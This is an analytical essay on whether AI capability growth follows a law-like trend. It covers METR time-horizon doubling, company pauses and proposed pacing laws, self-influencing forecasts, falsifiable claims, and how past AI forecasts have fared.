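| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release | Shelved for good or replaced | Astra 6.2 is out |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | In force as an experiment |

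Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in October, before its stock-market listing, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The article still concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could eventually settle such questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give them the same access as employees, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says neither has fully done so, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

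The financial reaction is some evidence against the view that competition always punishes restraint. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the delay became news, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) suggests that slower development could make the company more profitable. Of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% went on use that brought in revenue, while much of the rest went on training and research. Critics in Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) worry that a slowdown could also benefit leading companies by keeping smaller ones from catching up. But six weeks is too short to lose many customers, and a year's delay while competitors kept going would be a much better test of the determinists' argument.

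### What governments did

The American government did not try to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six leading technology companies signed that month, encourages outside checks but is voluntary. In December, any change was most likely to come from Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the dispute over who will write the rules.

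Amodei wants those rules to include compulsory limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues for slowing down but still rejects a full stop or pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. It would also let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this second measure to a cap on computing power, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he doesn't propose specific thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much it would slow AI development.

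Controls on chip exports are older and more forceful. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in December 2026 Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still disagreed about the controls. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, they trail by one and a half to three doublings at the recent pace. The controls may explain some of that gap, but we don't know how far behind Chinese companies would be without them. The controls have probably not slowed progress in the most advanced models at all, because as long as chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, which may well be an American AI company.

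Texas paused new connections of data centres to its electricity grid. This limits an input that every AI developer needs, but only in one state. Companies can build elsewhere, so a pause like this would mostly move construction. Many states would have to do the same before it had much effect on the world's supply of computing power.

### Whether any of this shows in the trend

Regulation and deliberate restraint have not visibly slowed METR's time-horizon trend so far, and it would be surprising if they had. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes it about 21% shorter on any later date than it would have been. OpenAI's September pause would have shortened it by about 6% at most. METR's estimates for the strongest models can be off by a factor of two, so neither effect would be visible on its graph. A single interruption would have to last at least four months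 to halve the horizon.

The timing is also wrong, because the models that companies released in autumn 2026 had mostly been in development before the pauses began, and the model that Anthropic delayed will not come out until some time after January. Meanwhile, there were new results. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. METR's latest evaluation also found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

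A pause in releases can make a graph of public models show slower progress even if researchers inside the company are advancing as fast as ever. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, long enough for a full doubling at the recent pace. During such a pause, researchers might even advance faster if they could use the unreleased model and didn't have to share its chips with customers.

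Slowing research has a more lasting effect, but only if it happens repeatedly. Suppose a company develops a new generation of models every six months and the horizon doubles every four. A single six-week delay would make all later models arrive six weeks late but leave the doubling time unchanged. If every generation took six weeks longer, the doubling time would rise to 4.9 months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would raise it to between 5.3 and 6 months if all work on the next generation had to stop, and by less if researchers could carry on with older models. Even six months is shorter than the seven-month doubling time that METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

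Nothing that happened in 2026 destroyed a capability. The closest case was the government's order to take Anthropic's Fable offline, which stopped its use for a few weeks. Losing the ability to build frontier models would probably require something like the long gap before Flamanville, when experienced people left and nobody trained replacements. Moving 100 researchers to safety work for a few months is a much smaller disruption.

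### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People react to forecasts about themselves, whereas predicting an eclipse doesn't affect the moon. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which Oedipus's father brings about a prophecy by trying to escape it. Chipmakers' road map for Moore's law also influenced what it predicted.

METR's graph may have encouraged both restraint and investment in AI. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped to prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the subject reached the front pages in summer 2026. They also suppose that it persuaded many people that AI investments would pay off, but they don't try to measure either effect. Better evidence comes from people who then acted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's first reason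 for slowing down is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026. When Anthropic called for slower development in June, it also reported that task lengths were doubling about every four months instead of every seven, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Suppose the doubling time would be four months if nobody published a forecast, and that alarming forecasts lead to restraint, so that

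actual doubling time = 4 + ½ × (8 − published doubling time)

for any published figure below eight months. Someone who publishes four months will be wrong, because the reaction stretches the doubling time to six. Someone who publishes 5.3 months will be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions, as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

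Political reactions are often abrupt, which can make it impossible to publish an accurate forecast. Suppose the doubling time would be four months without intervention, but any published forecast below five months would lead to a treaty that stretched it to ten. Every published forecast would then be wrong, because a forecast below five months would trigger the treaty and any other forecast would leave the doubling time at four. Nobody knows how governments will react to a forecast of AI progress, because they have hardly reacted yet.

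People may not react much to evidence of a dangerous trend. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began in 1958. The curve made people aware of a dangerous trend and contributed to decades of climate negotiations, but carbon dioxide levels are still rising. Burning coal and oil remained profitable for each country whatever the others did, the sort of competition Dafoe describes. AI has far fewer producers than carbon dioxide, so restraint should be easier to organise, but each producer may have a stronger incentive to continue.

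Restraint could also make the trend more regular. In November, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had fallen over time and proposed using this measure to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and it falls as pretraining improves. If companies agreed on a schedule for lowering perplexity and kept to it, AI progress might become very steady, as chip progress did under the road map. Extrapolating the trend would then give accurate forecasts as long as the agreement lasted.

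## Which observations would count against a law-like trend

If AI companies kept to an agreed schedule, their progress would be steady whether or not technology follows a law. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence for a law unless the people who cite it said beforehand what would have proved them wrong. Most positions in this dispute become testable once somebody specifies a quantity to measure, a predicted value and a date.

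### Claims that can fail

The thresholds in this table are illustrations. A defender of any of these claims could choose others, but would have to choose them before the data come in.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it | Excuse that would empty it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | The 50% time horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2029 | A doubling time below three months or above six over those three years | "The real trend started later" |
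| Growth at some rate | The record on a fixed test with room to improve rises every year | Two years without a clear new record | "The next method will restart it" |
| Growth conditional on inputs | If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the doubling time rises from 4 months to between 5.4 and 7 | Capability slows while compute keeps its pace, or keeps its pace long after compute slows | "Some input that nobody measures must have changed" |
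| Imminent ceiling | The horizon levels off below a stated length, such as 200 hours, by the end of 2027 | A model clearly exceeds that length | "The ceiling is a little higher" |
| Slow diffusion | In 2036 people still do most of the tasks that AI could already do more cheaply in 2026 | Half of employers hand such tasks to AI within three years | "Those tasks were never the essential work" |
| Constant automation hazard | Machines take over about 16% of people's remaining tasks in ten years | Less than 8% or more than 30%, on a list fixed in advance | "That task shouldn't have been on the list" |

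Faster growth refutes a constant rate as surely as a slowdown does, though people who expect rapid progress often treat it as confirmation. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the doubling time falls to two months, the horizon grows 64-fold, and if growth stops, the horizon stays the same. The forecast is wrong by a factor of eight in both cases.

Anthropic's recent progress may already count against a constant rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on the company's own capability index, METR found progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A constant rate would mean a ratio of 1, which is outside that interval. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A defender of the constant rate could cite this warning, but would need separate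 evidence for it.

If compute growth falls and the doubling time lengthens by about the predicted amount, that refutes the constant rate and supports the conditional claim. If compute growth falls but capability keeps its pace for years, the conditional claim fails, and this would be the best evidence for a law. We learn little while compute and capability both keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* also claims that once performance on a task starts to improve substantially with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. This narrower claim could fail even while compute grows.

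METR's study poses a problem for a version of the conditional claim that counts only compute and human researchers as inputs. METR rules out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration and, with great uncertainty, attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If METR is right, a defender of the claim could count AI systems that do research as another input, provided that input is measured separately, for example by the compute those systems use. Inferring the input from the progress it is supposed to explain would be circular.

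### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Forecasting a test score from a trend requires assuming that METR has timed people correctly, that companies release their best models and that nothing interrupts their supply of chips. If the score is lower than forecast, the error could be in any of these assumptions rather than in the trend.

The same is true in physics. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1974 that Newton's theory of gravity implies nothing about where a planet will be until astronomers add assumptions, such as that no unknown body is pulling on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains how Lakatos built an account of science around this problem. In his terms, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that scientists refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails.

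Scientists are often right to keep a law when an observation seems to contradict it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. An astronomer looked there and wrote to him two days later that the planet "really exists" (Mayer, 2012). Putnam (1975) gives the positron as another discovery that came from preserving older laws where possible.

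Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury's orbit deviated from the prediction, but nobody ever found it. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades anyway, until Einstein's explained the orbit. Although an unseen planet was the correct explanation only for Uranus, it was a reasonable one in both cases because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

Lakatos turned this into a criterion. A programme is progressive if its revised theories predict new and surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only explain failures after they happen.

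If public models fall behind METR's trend line, a defender of the trend could say that companies are holding back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos in early 2026. If so, the withheld models should score close to that line once outsiders test them. A defender who says only that tests no longer capture what models can do hasn't made a prediction that anyone can check.

Lakatos's criterion has no deadline, though. He thought a degenerating programme could recover, so a determined defender never has to concede. Forecasters therefore also need to set a date after which a failed prediction counts against the trend.

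Conditions can also excuse too much. The encyclopedia's example is Thomas Piketty's theory that inequality will probably grow under capitalism "unless something unexpected happens" or people decide to act. Almost no observation could count against a forecast of AI progress with that condition. If the condition were instead "as long as compute grows at least threefold a year", the forecast would fail if compute grew that fast and the predicted progress didn't follow.

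### Four excuses and how to block them

Changing the benchmark is the easiest way to make a failed forecast look correct, because results vary widely between tests. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results at between a month and several years. METR's estimate for the strongest public model was then about 12 hours. Switching to these software tasks would add almost four doublings even at the low end of Redwood's range, enough to hide a 15-month halt in progress. Naam's estimates are much lower than METR's, with an 80% horizon on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

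Forecasters should name the version of the test they will use to judge a forecast. If researchers have to replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models, as METR did in January 2026, and agree on how to convert scores between them before the next result.

There may be a good reason to replace this particular measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that few tasks are intrinsically a year long, and that most large software projects are more like collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore divide up much larger ones among themselves. Measured horizons could then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. A forecaster who expects this should say so now, because the same argument would look like an excuse if made afterwards.

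Defenders of a trend can also make it fit new data by moving the starting date. On METR's January data, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Forecasters can prevent this by recording the starting date when they make a forecast and scoring the forecast only on models released afterward.

The success threshold matters just as much. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was ten times the 80% horizon. Someone who predicted the 80% horizon but later reported the 50% horizon would overstate the result by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Forecasts should state the success rate, and preferably give separate numbers for 50% and 80%.

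The last excuse is that the next method will restart growth. New methods have done this before, so defenders of the trend should be allowed this argument, but they should give a date by which the new method must show results and a probability that it will. Growth that resumes after that date belongs to a new trend. Likewise, when a model passes a ceiling that sceptics predicted, their prediction has failed, and a higher ceiling is a new prediction.

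*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

Even a forecaster with no excuses might have to wait a long time for a verdict, because measurements of the strongest models are so imprecise. Suppose the doubling time rises from four months to eight. After t months, the horizon falls short of the old trend by

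shortfall in doublings = t/4 − t/8 = t/8

After a year, the shortfall is 1.5 doublings, so the horizon is about a third of what it would have been on the old trend. This could still be hard to notice, because METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of log₂(55/8.5) ≈ 2.7 doublings. The shortfall would take between 21 and 22 months to exceed that width.

Waiting for the gap to exceed the whole interval is about the right standard. If METR measures one model at the start and one at the end, both with errors of this size, a gap of 2.7 doublings gives roughly an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Researchers often aim for that much statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real change.

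The table shows the wait for other changes from a four-month doubling time. The last column assumes better tests narrow the interval until its upper end is twice its lower end.

| New doubling time | Shortfall after a year | Wait with the Mythos interval | Wait with a narrow interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.6 doublings | 54 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 1 doubling | 32 months | 12 months |
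| 8 months | 1.5 doublings | 22 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 2 doublings | 16 months | 6 months |
| No growth | 3 doublings | 11 months | 4 months |

A speed-up to a doubling time of two months would take as long to detect as a complete halt, because each would change the growth rate by a quarter of a doubling per month. The waiting period that Amodei proposes between generations of models would lengthen the doubling time to between 5.3 and 6 months. If errors were as large as those for Mythos, it would take about three years to detect this slowdown.

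Testing more models shortens the wait. If METR tested a new model every two months and the errors were independent, it could detect the change from four months to eight after about 16 months. In practice, models share some errors because they all attempt the same tasks. These shared errors cancel out when researchers estimate the slope, which makes the change easier to detect. But companies release models at irregular intervals, and some models are better than others, which adds noise. Adding more long tasks would help most. Kinniment and colleagues added some in November, although they say that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

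Forecasters can learn from a result before it is statistically significant. Suppose someone initially considers doubling times of four and eight months equally likely. If a model scores exactly on the eight-month line after a year, the odds shift to about 3 to 1 in favour of the slowdown. A score on that line after 21 and a half months would put the odds at about 47 to 1. Evidence of a slowdown therefore builds gradually, so it would be a mistake to treat the trend as unbroken until the end of that period.

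### The record so far

PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports forecasts that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made in September 2025 by extending existing trends. He expected models to be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and at least one model to match human experts across multiple industries before the end of that year.

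The first forecast was right at a 50% success rate, where METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, but wrong at 80%, where the same model reached only about four hours. Whether the second was right depends on the test. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of the tasks in GDPval, a test of short assignments from 44 occupations. But in November 2026 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for only 41% of freelance projects. Schrittwieser had used GDPval, so it seems fair to count the forecast as correct, though the GDPval result doesn't show that AI matches experts at whole jobs.

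The most detailed grading is of AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories. The average across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. The group prefers the 65% figure.

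Their results for single measures varied much more. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. Readers had only the graph to rely on, so 0.66 is the fairer grade.

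The authors also found that AI had sped up research less than they predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the line had the expected slope but started lower. They had independent evidence for the lower start, including a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. Without such evidence, the explanation could easily be an excuse. They still got the level wrong, but the growth was consistent with their forecast.

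A version of the AI 2027 model that matches the scenario's pace predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That prediction will probably prove much too high, because a horizon of four hours in spring that doubles every four months would reach only about 16 hours by December. Yet thezvi considers METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 may therefore be too fast on task length but too slow on research.

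Other forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, recent models complete tasks of about a working week and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Cotra's first forecast was clearly too low, but she now seems to have raised it too far.

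Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten by then. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had clearly done two of them, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether it could write a paper for a top mathematics journal, and nobody had used AI to organise a whole wedding. Cotra thinks milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she predicted, but ten tasks are too few to tell whether progress is ahead of her forecast or in line with it.

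Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament failed more clearly. Experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with a strong forecasting record gave 2.3%. AI reached gold in July 2025. Most questions for the institute's newer expert panel concern 2027, 2030 and 2040, so it is too early to grade them.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is even less useful for testing a rate. In its question about "weakly general" AI, forecasters predict when one system will meet four criteria, including learning an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The median answer is a date for one event, and a late resolution might only mean that nobody had tried the Atari game. Such dates also move with opinion, and a change of opinion is evidence about experts rather than a new measurement of AI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell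 happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experts expecting AGI later than they had a year earlier, and then reversing course within months.

A forecaster can predict the inputs correctly and still miss the result. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's older forecast, which was based on comparisons with biological brains. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. A test of the conditional claim therefore also has to fix the assumed rate of algorithmic progress in advance.

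Hit rates alone are weak evidence, because forecasters choose their own questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018. That record would be excellent if the forecasts had seemed unlikely when they were made, but poor if they had seemed nearly certain.

### Which forecasts resolve next

Several forecasts come due at the end of December. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* reports that contributors to the newsletter Understanding AI gave a 55% chance that AI would complete 20-hour software tasks by then, and METR's update suggests that it has. One of the contributors also gave a 90% chance that American economic growth would stay below 3.5%, which official figures will settle in 2027. If both forecasts are right, they will support the view that AI capability can grow quickly while the economy changes slowly.

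Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. AI has already proved unsolved theorems, so Anthropic could be tempted to claim success based on mathematics alone, even though the definition also requires the other abilities.

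Infobae reports that METR's study also found no evidence of limits in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Both could be right if progress slows without stopping, so testing one view against the other would require METR and Ord to agree beforehand on a numerical threshold for slowing.

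### Tests that opponents could agree on

The two sides of this debate have rarely agreed on tests. In 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of AI 2027's authors published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about their shared views. They agreed that AI systems would probably soon reach the maximum scores on most existing benchmarks. High scores on those benchmarks therefore can't show which side is right.

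The clearest exception is a bet from the end of 2024 between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027. One task is writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* puts the chance that AI can do this by the same date at 85%. The bet will show who judged AI's abilities better, but it doesn't test whether the rate is constant, because AI could fail at three of the tasks while its time horizon kept doubling on schedule.

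METR's new judgement tasks might be a better way to test the two camps' views. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful in 2026. Each side could now predict what share the staff will find useful in November 2027, if they don't know whether a person or a model wrote them. People who expect progress in programming to carry over to judgement should predict a large share, and Kapoor would presumably predict a small one.
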